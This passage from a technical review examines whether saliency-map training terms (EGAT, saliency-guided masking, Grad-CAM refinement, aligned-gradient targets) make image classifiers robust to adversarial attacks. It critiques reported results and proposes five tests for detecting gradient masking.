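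Adding the guide to the adversarial term did not consistently improve the maps. The same measure rose on four of the eight sets and fell on the other four. The second measure, the probability lost when only the highlighted area remains, got worse on six of the eight.

EGAT therefore protects the prediction, but the ablation provides no evidence that the guide helps. The stability term's contribution is unknown because Chen, Chen and colleagues never removed it alone or compared EGAT with plain PGD training. The only evidence that EGAT protects the map is three example images in which the map stayed on the dog under attack. Human-made guides raised accuracy on unfamiliar sets of photographs, in one case from 46.59% to 56.80%, but that test involved no attack.

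### Masking the least salient pixels

Saliency-guided training, which researchers introduced in 2021 to produce cleaner maps, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel.
2. Replace the share $k$ of pixels with the lowest gradients by random values.
3. Run the network on both versions, and add the divergence between the two outputs to the loss.

It isn't obvious that this should stop attacks, because the pixels it overwrites have the smallest gradients and so are, to a first approximation, the least useful to an attacker. However, the random values are large changes, so the term may make the model's output less sensitive even to inputs far from the original image.

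Guesmi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with FGSM, PGD and BIM with momentum. On MNIST under FGSM at 0.25, accuracy was 27.88% with ordinary training, 51.79% with 30% of pixels masked and 44.29% with 50% masked. On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points under FGSM at 0.025, or about 6/255. They present this as contradicting earlier findings. *Does Saliency-Based Training Bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?* (Karkehabadi, 2023) had examined the same question.

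They also combined masking with adversarial training. Their variant, ASGT, attacks the image first, then masks the attacked copy and makes its output match that of the clean image. An earlier method, from *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022), masks first and attacks afterwards, and aims mainly to help medical classifiers cope with images from new sources. These are the MNIST results under PGD at 0.2:

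| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.36% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 8.33% |
| Saliency-guided | 49.08% |
| Masked, then attacked | 48.95% |
| Attacked, then masked (ASGT) | 55.69% |

The comparison with adversarial training is unfair because it used FGSM training instead of PGD training, the proper standard. The network performed worse after FGSM training than after ordinary training, which is a familiar failure of training with one-step attacks. Guesmi and colleagues don't say how many steps their PGD attack took, so it may also have been weak.

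The study also lacks a control with random masks. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so overwriting the least salient half with random values adds heavy noise there. Noise explained most of SAT's gains on Tiny ImageNet, and it could explain some of the gains here. So far, saliency-guided training seems to give predictions some protection against simple attacks. It also makes the maps cleaner, but Guesmi and colleagues did not test whether the maps resist attack.

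### Grad-CAM-guided refinement

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, masked the training images once, before retraining, instead of adding a term to the loss. They rescaled Grad-CAM maps to run from 0 to 1 and built three kinds of mask:

- **Binary.** Keep a pixel if its value in a ResNet-50's map $H$ exceeds 0.8 times the map's average, and set it to zero otherwise.
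- **Blurred.** Keep the salient pixels and replace the others with a blurred version of the image.
- **Difference.** Subtract the ResNet-50's map from that of the smaller network under training, set negative values to zero and rescale the result to $D$. Then multiply the image by $1-D$, which dims areas that only the smaller network relies on.

Wang and colleagues then retrained the smaller network for 100 epochs on the masked images and attacked it with FGSM and PGD. They also made masked versions of the test sets, but don't make clear whether they attacked the masked or the original images. If the defence needs masks at test time, it depends on maps that an attacker can manipulate.

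Blurred masks gave the largest reported improvement under PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 0.00% to 10.17% at a perturbation budget of 0.02 and to 9.89% at 0.10. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing scores 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy was about 1%, which is also what guessing scores. A network that gave every image the same label would get these scores, and its accuracy would stay flat as the budget grew, as it did here.

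Difference masks raised accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.01 from 28.26% to 30.37%, but lowered it under PGD from 8.91% to 8.26%. Binary masks also helped against FGSM, but helped against PGD only at the smallest budgets. These results do not show that the masks usefully protect the prediction, and Wang and colleagues did not attack the maps.

### Needs and costs

| Method | Extra needs | Prediction | Map |
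|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues' stability term | An attack on the map in every batch, second derivatives | Not tested | Protected on MNIST |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | Thousands of noisy copies per image at test time | Not protected | Guaranteed for tiny changes |
| Large learning rate | Tuning | Not tested | Protected, except attention maps |
| SAT | Boxes, outlines or a teacher network | Little more than noise gives | Not tested |
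| EGAT | PGD examples and a guide map | Protected by the adversarial term | Three examples |
| Saliency-guided training | A gradient and a masked copy of each image | Some protection in limited tests | Cleaner, not attacked |
| Grad-CAM-guided refinement | A second network and masked data | No useful protection against PGD | Not tested |

Terms that contain an input gradient need double backpropagation, as the plain gradient penalty does. Levine and colleagues' term takes much more computation than that penalty, because the search for $\tilde x$ runs for up to 15 steps from each of three starting points, and each step also needs second derivatives. They used softplus activations to make those derivatives usable.

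Saliency-guided training avoids second derivatives because it uses the gradient only to choose pixels, but it still needs about as many passes per batch as a gradient penalty. Grad-CAM terms can take less compute. In a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer, the channel weights for a logit are that layer's weights, so an ordinary backward pass is enough.

Several methods try to avoid the repeated attack steps of adversarial training. SAT with ready-made boxes takes no more passes than ordinary training. In *Towards Gradient-Based Saliency Consensus Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) train the network's map to match an estimated target map, without generating perturbations over many iterations. They report better robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with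 smoothing of the feature maps inside the network. This smoothing changes the architecture and adds no map term to the loss.

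## Testing whether a saliency term made the model robust

Robust training reliably changes a network's saliency maps, but changing the maps doesn't necessarily make a network robust. Clean maps could be a by-product of robustness, and a network might be trained to produce them without becoming robust.

### Alignment between gradient and image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, asked why the gradient maps of robust networks look more like the image. They defined the robustness $\rho(x)$ of an image $x$ as the Euclidean distance to the nearest image that gets a different label. For a linear two-class model with score $\langle x,z\rangle$, the gradient is $z$ and

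$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. They call the middle expression the alignment, so in this model alignment and robustness are the same number. Take the image $(3,4)$, which has length 5. If the gradient is $(1,0)$, both are 3. If the gradient is $(3,4)$, it points the same way as the image and both reach their maximum of 5.

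Adding a constant $b$ to the score makes robustness and alignment unequal. Robustness becomes $|\langle x,z\rangle+b|/\|z\|$, but the alignment doesn't depend on $b$. With a gradient of $(3,4)$ and $b=-24$, the alignment is still 5, but the decision boundary is only 0.2 away. Even in a model this simple, a perfectly aligned gradient doesn't guarantee robustness. ReLU networks resemble the model with a constant, because each logit is the gradient times the input plus a contribution from the biases.

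Etmann and colleagues tested the link in real networks by training them on MNIST and ImageNet with gradient penalties of different strengths. Networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment, though on MNIST the alignment eventually levelled off. For individual images, robustness and alignment were closely related on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. A well-aligned map of a photograph is therefore weak evidence that the photograph is hard to attack.

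Other kinds of robust training have similar effects. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found perceptually aligned gradients with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. Gradients are perceptually aligned if following them towards a class adds features that people associate with that class. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, argue that adversarial training has this effect because it keeps the gradients closer to the set of realistic images.

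However, more robustness doesn't always bring better gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared input gradients with the direction that makes an image more probable. Under three kinds of robust training, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell.

### Shape and texture

Zhang and Zhu found that the SmoothGrad maps of adversarially trained networks follow the contours of objects, while those of ordinary networks are noisier. To measure the networks' reliance on shape, they redrew test photographs in other visual styles, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the shapes. For each network, they took the photographs it had originally classified correctly and counted how many it still classified correctly after the redrawing. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, they included as a control an underfitted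 network, trained on clean images to a similar accuracy.

These are the results for a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. The training budgets are presumably in pixel values out of 255.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on restyled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01% | 7.25% |
| Underfitted | 0.01% | 7.16% |
| PGD, budget 8 | 14.25% | 18.81% |
| PGD, budget 1 | 0.18% | 18.31% |
| FGSM, budget 8 | 0.01% | 15.07% |

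Adversarial training made the networks depend less on texture, and underfitting doesn't explain the change. The network in the last row learned to rely more on shape, and its accuracy on restyled images more than doubled, but PGD still fooled it almost every time. The gain was smaller on Caltech-256, a set of higher-resolution photographs, where accuracy rose from 16.83% to between 19.75% and 22.53%.

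### Why the maps become sparse

A theorem explains another common change, that adversarial training leaves most gradient values close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* considers a training loss with two additions. One measures how far an attack within the budget $\epsilon$ can push the output towards the wrong label, and the other is weight decay, which penalises large weights. As the training set and the network grow, $\epsilon$ and the weight decay shrink to zero at matching rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

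$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The first term is the average $L_1$ norm of the gradient over the data distribution $\mu$. In the second, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights must be to represent the function $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget.

An $L_1$ penalty favours sparse gradients. The gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$ have nearly the same Euclidean length, but their $L_1$ norms are 1 and 1.42, so the penalty is smaller when the gradient is concentrated on one pixel.

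The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. It assumes that the data have a positive density everywhere in the input region, whereas real images fill only a thin part of pixel space. The loss in the proof matches standard adversarial training only in special cases, which don't include the cross-entropy loss that most networks use. Experiments suggest the effect extends further, since larger training budgets gave sparser gradients in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

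However, the sparsity depends on the type of attack. Adversarial training against $L_2$ attacks did not raise a sparsity score that ignores the gradient's overall size. Training for robustness therefore does not always make maps sparser, and the theorem does not imply that sparse maps produce robustness.

### Sparser but less stable

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi found that adversarial training can also make maps worse in one respect. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the saliency. They also measured relative output stability, which compares the change in the map to the change in the logits when a perturbation doesn't change the label. Despite the name, a higher score means a less stable map.

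The table gives results for plain gradient maps. The training budget for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 was different from the one for Imagenette, so the accuracies are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Training | Gini index | Output instability | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.54 | 11.03 | 9.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 0.74 | 13.12 | 67.7% |
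| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 0.73 | 11.77 | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.49 | 2.33 | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.68 | 2.55 | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 0.67 | 2.54 | 53.9% |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 0.51 | 2.74 | 1.6% |
| Imagenette | Adversarial | 0.53 | 2.88 | 12.2% |
| Imagenette | Adversarial, smoothed | 0.54 | 2.77 | 13.5% |

Adversarial training increased output instability, the change in the saliency map relative to the change in the logits, on all three datasets. But when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images, the maps of adversarially trained models changed less. Both results can hold if adversarial training reduces the change in the logits by a larger factor than the change in the maps.

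The remedy blurs the feature maps after an early layer, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights and adds the result to the original feature maps. This recovered about two thirds of the saliency maps' lost stability on Fashion-MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy hardly changed on either dataset, so stabilizing the saliency maps did not make the network more robust.

They also showed maps of 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' ratings of how well the maps explained the decision were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Their ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. When choosing the clearest map, 58% of the students picked the smoothed network's. The students preferred these maps even though smoothing had slightly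 lowered robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets the images came from.

### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They trained only on clean images and used the loss

$$J(x)+\lambda\sum_c\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xz_c(x),\,g_c(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $g_c$ is a target gradient. The cosine compares only directions, so the term doesn't directly reward small gradients.

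Three of their targets have the form $g_c(x)=r_c-x$, which points from the image towards a representative $r_c$ of the class. This was an arbitrary training image, the class average or the class's nearest training image. The fourth target comes from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step:

$$g_c(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the direction that most increases the probability of class $c$. Ganz and colleagues computed it at a medium noise level.

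They attacked the networks with AutoAttack. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | $L_2$, 0.5 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
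| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

This is good evidence that a term about gradient directions can make a network more robust without training it on attacked images. A vision transformer trained from scratch with diffusion targets did even better, scoring 61.02% under the $L_2$ attack, compared with 42.99% for $L_2$ adversarial training. Adding the targets to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also raised its accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

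It is less clear that perceptual alignment is the cause. An arbitrary picture of a horse worked about as well as the class average, even though it only crudely explains what would make another image a horse. The reason may be simpler. Subtracting the targets for two classes cancels $x$ and leaves $r_i-r_j$, which is the same for every image. If the gradients have suitable lengths, the network learns to separate each pair of classes along one fixed direction, much as a linear model would. This could reduce curvature whether or not the gradients make sense to a person.

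Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye. They found that a larger $\lambda$ gave both better-looking gradients and more robustness, but changing $\lambda$ may also change other properties, such as the gradient's size.

Etmann and colleagues had warned about this kind of confusion. They suggested a possible alignment penalty:

$$\|x\|^2\|\nabla z\|^2-\langle x,\nabla z\rangle^2$$

For the image $(3,4)$ and the gradient $(1,0)$, the penalty is $25-9=16$. Turning the gradient to $(0.6,0.8)$, parallel to the image, lowers the penalty to 0, but halving the gradient without turning it lowers the penalty to 4. A network trained with this penalty could therefore become robust because its gradients shrank, even if they did not align with the image.

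### Training towards a robust network's maps

Noack and colleagues took more care to separate the two effects. One term in their loss turns the gradient of the true class's logit towards a target map, and another shrinks that gradient. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with values near the average set to zero. As a control, they shuffled the pixels of each target map, which keeps its values but destroys its spatial pattern.

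The table gives results for a large residual network on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD. "Robust" and "ordinary" describe the network that supplied the maps. All rows except the first and last have similar clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean | $L_2$, 80/255 | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Jacobian penalty | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
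| Shuffled robust SmoothGrad | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Ordinary SmoothGrad | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Robust gradient | 85.39% | 62.45% | 39.93% | 8.20% |
| Robust SmoothGrad | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

Shuffled maps produced 89% of the improvement under the $L_2$ attack and 62% at 4/255, probably because the loss still shrinks the gradient. At 8/255 they produced only 13%, so the pattern of the map mattered most against the largest changes.

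A separate MNIST experiment also suggests that the pattern in the maps matters. As Noack and colleagues shuffled more of each map, robust accuracy fell even though the gradients shrank. The shuffled maps were at a slight disadvantage because the team reused loss weights tuned for unshuffled maps.

Training with SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network worked no better than training with shuffled maps. The useful maps came from an adversarially trained network, so the method partly transfers that network's robustness. Noack and colleagues argue that it does more, because SmoothGrad maps worked better than plain gradients from the same network. On MNIST at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25, the new network was also more accurate under attack than the one that supplied its maps, at 41.22% against 32.07%. Noack and colleagues don't propose the method as a practical defence.

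### How gradient masking produces false gains

As with defensive distillation, training can make an attack fail without moving the decision boundary. Scaling up every logit shrinks the loss gradient. If scaling raises the true class's lead from 5 logits to 150, the loss gradient contains a factor of about $e^{-150}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the image wrongly appears safe.

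The gradient can also lead an attack away from a nearby adversarial example. For example, moving left from an image might lower the true class's lead from 1 to 0.5, where it stays, while moving right raises the lead slightly before it drops below zero at a distance of 0.03. An attack that follows the gradient goes left and fails, but one that tries both directions succeeds. Saliency terms could encourage such misleading gradients because they usually control the gradient only at the training image, where the attack starts.

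The clearest sign of gradient masking is a gradient-free attack that succeeds on images where a gradient attack failed. The gradient-free attack has less information, so it should normally do worse. For similar reasons, it is suspicious when a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, or when adversarial examples made on another network work better than a direct attack.

### Five tests for a saliency term

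1. Run a strong attack suite such as AutoAttack, and count an image as robust only if every attack in the suite fails. A network trained with a saliency term is an ordinary classifier once training ends, so AutoAttack needs no modification.
2. Report a gradient-free attack separately. AutoAttack includes one, Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. If it fails, that alone doesn't rule out masking, because the search may have been too short.
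3. Increase the budget until accuracy collapses. With pixels between 0 and 1, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, so no network can stay above about 10% on ten equally common classes. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack is failing.
4. Compare with adversarial training that uses the same amount of computation. At the five and eight passes per batch that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted, 160 epochs with a gradient penalty take as many passes as 100 epochs of three-step adversarial training. The total should include any extra network that supplies maps.
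5. Repeat the training with random or shuffled maps. Shuffling pixels tests whether the map's pattern matters, and giving each image another image's map tests whether the match matters. The control needs its own tuning.

The first three tests check whether the robustness is real. The last two check whether the saliency term is worth using and whether the map causes the gain.

### Two regularisers under these tests

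| Test | Ganz and colleagues, diffusion targets | Noack and colleagues, robust SmoothGrad targets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attack suite | Passed | Not run |
| Gradient-free attack | Passed as part of AutoAttack | Not run |
| Growing budgets | Accuracy fell as expected | Accuracy fell as expected |
| Adversarial training with equal computation | Mixed results, computation not matched | Behind on CIFAR-10, and needs more computation |
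| Random or shuffled maps | Not run | Passed, though shuffled maps gave much of the gain |

Ganz and colleagues have better evidence that the robustness is real. When they doubled the attack budgets, accuracy with diffusion targets fell from 55.39% to 30.43% under $L_2$ attacks and from 23.97% to 1.92% under $L_\infty$ attacks. They didn't test a budget so large that every network must fail, but gradient masking would be unlikely to produce these results under AutoAttack.

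The comparison with adversarial training is harder to judge. At the doubled $L_2$ budget, the network with diffusion targets beat the $L_2$ adversarially trained one by 30.43% to 18.81%. However, the adversarially trained network was trained for the smaller budget, and its clean accuracy was 8 percentage points higher. A fairer baseline would be a network adversarially trained with a budget large enough to lower its clean accuracy to about 79%, matching the network with diffusion targets.

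In a timing test, their method was 2.13 times as fast as adversarial training with seven PGD steps, but this excludes the several hours needed to train the diffusion model. They also chose $\lambda$ separately for each dataset and type of target, while adversarial training used the same general settings as their method.

Noack and colleagues have the better evidence that the saliency map matters, but they tested only with PGD. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 92.35% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 to 11.52%, close to chance, at 0.3, so the attack wasn't obviously failing. Their method can't save computation over adversarial training, because the maps come from an adversarially trained network.

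Each team ran a test that the other did not. Ganz and colleagues could shuffle the diffusion targets, and Noack and colleagues could test their networks against AutoAttack. Both teams have published their code.
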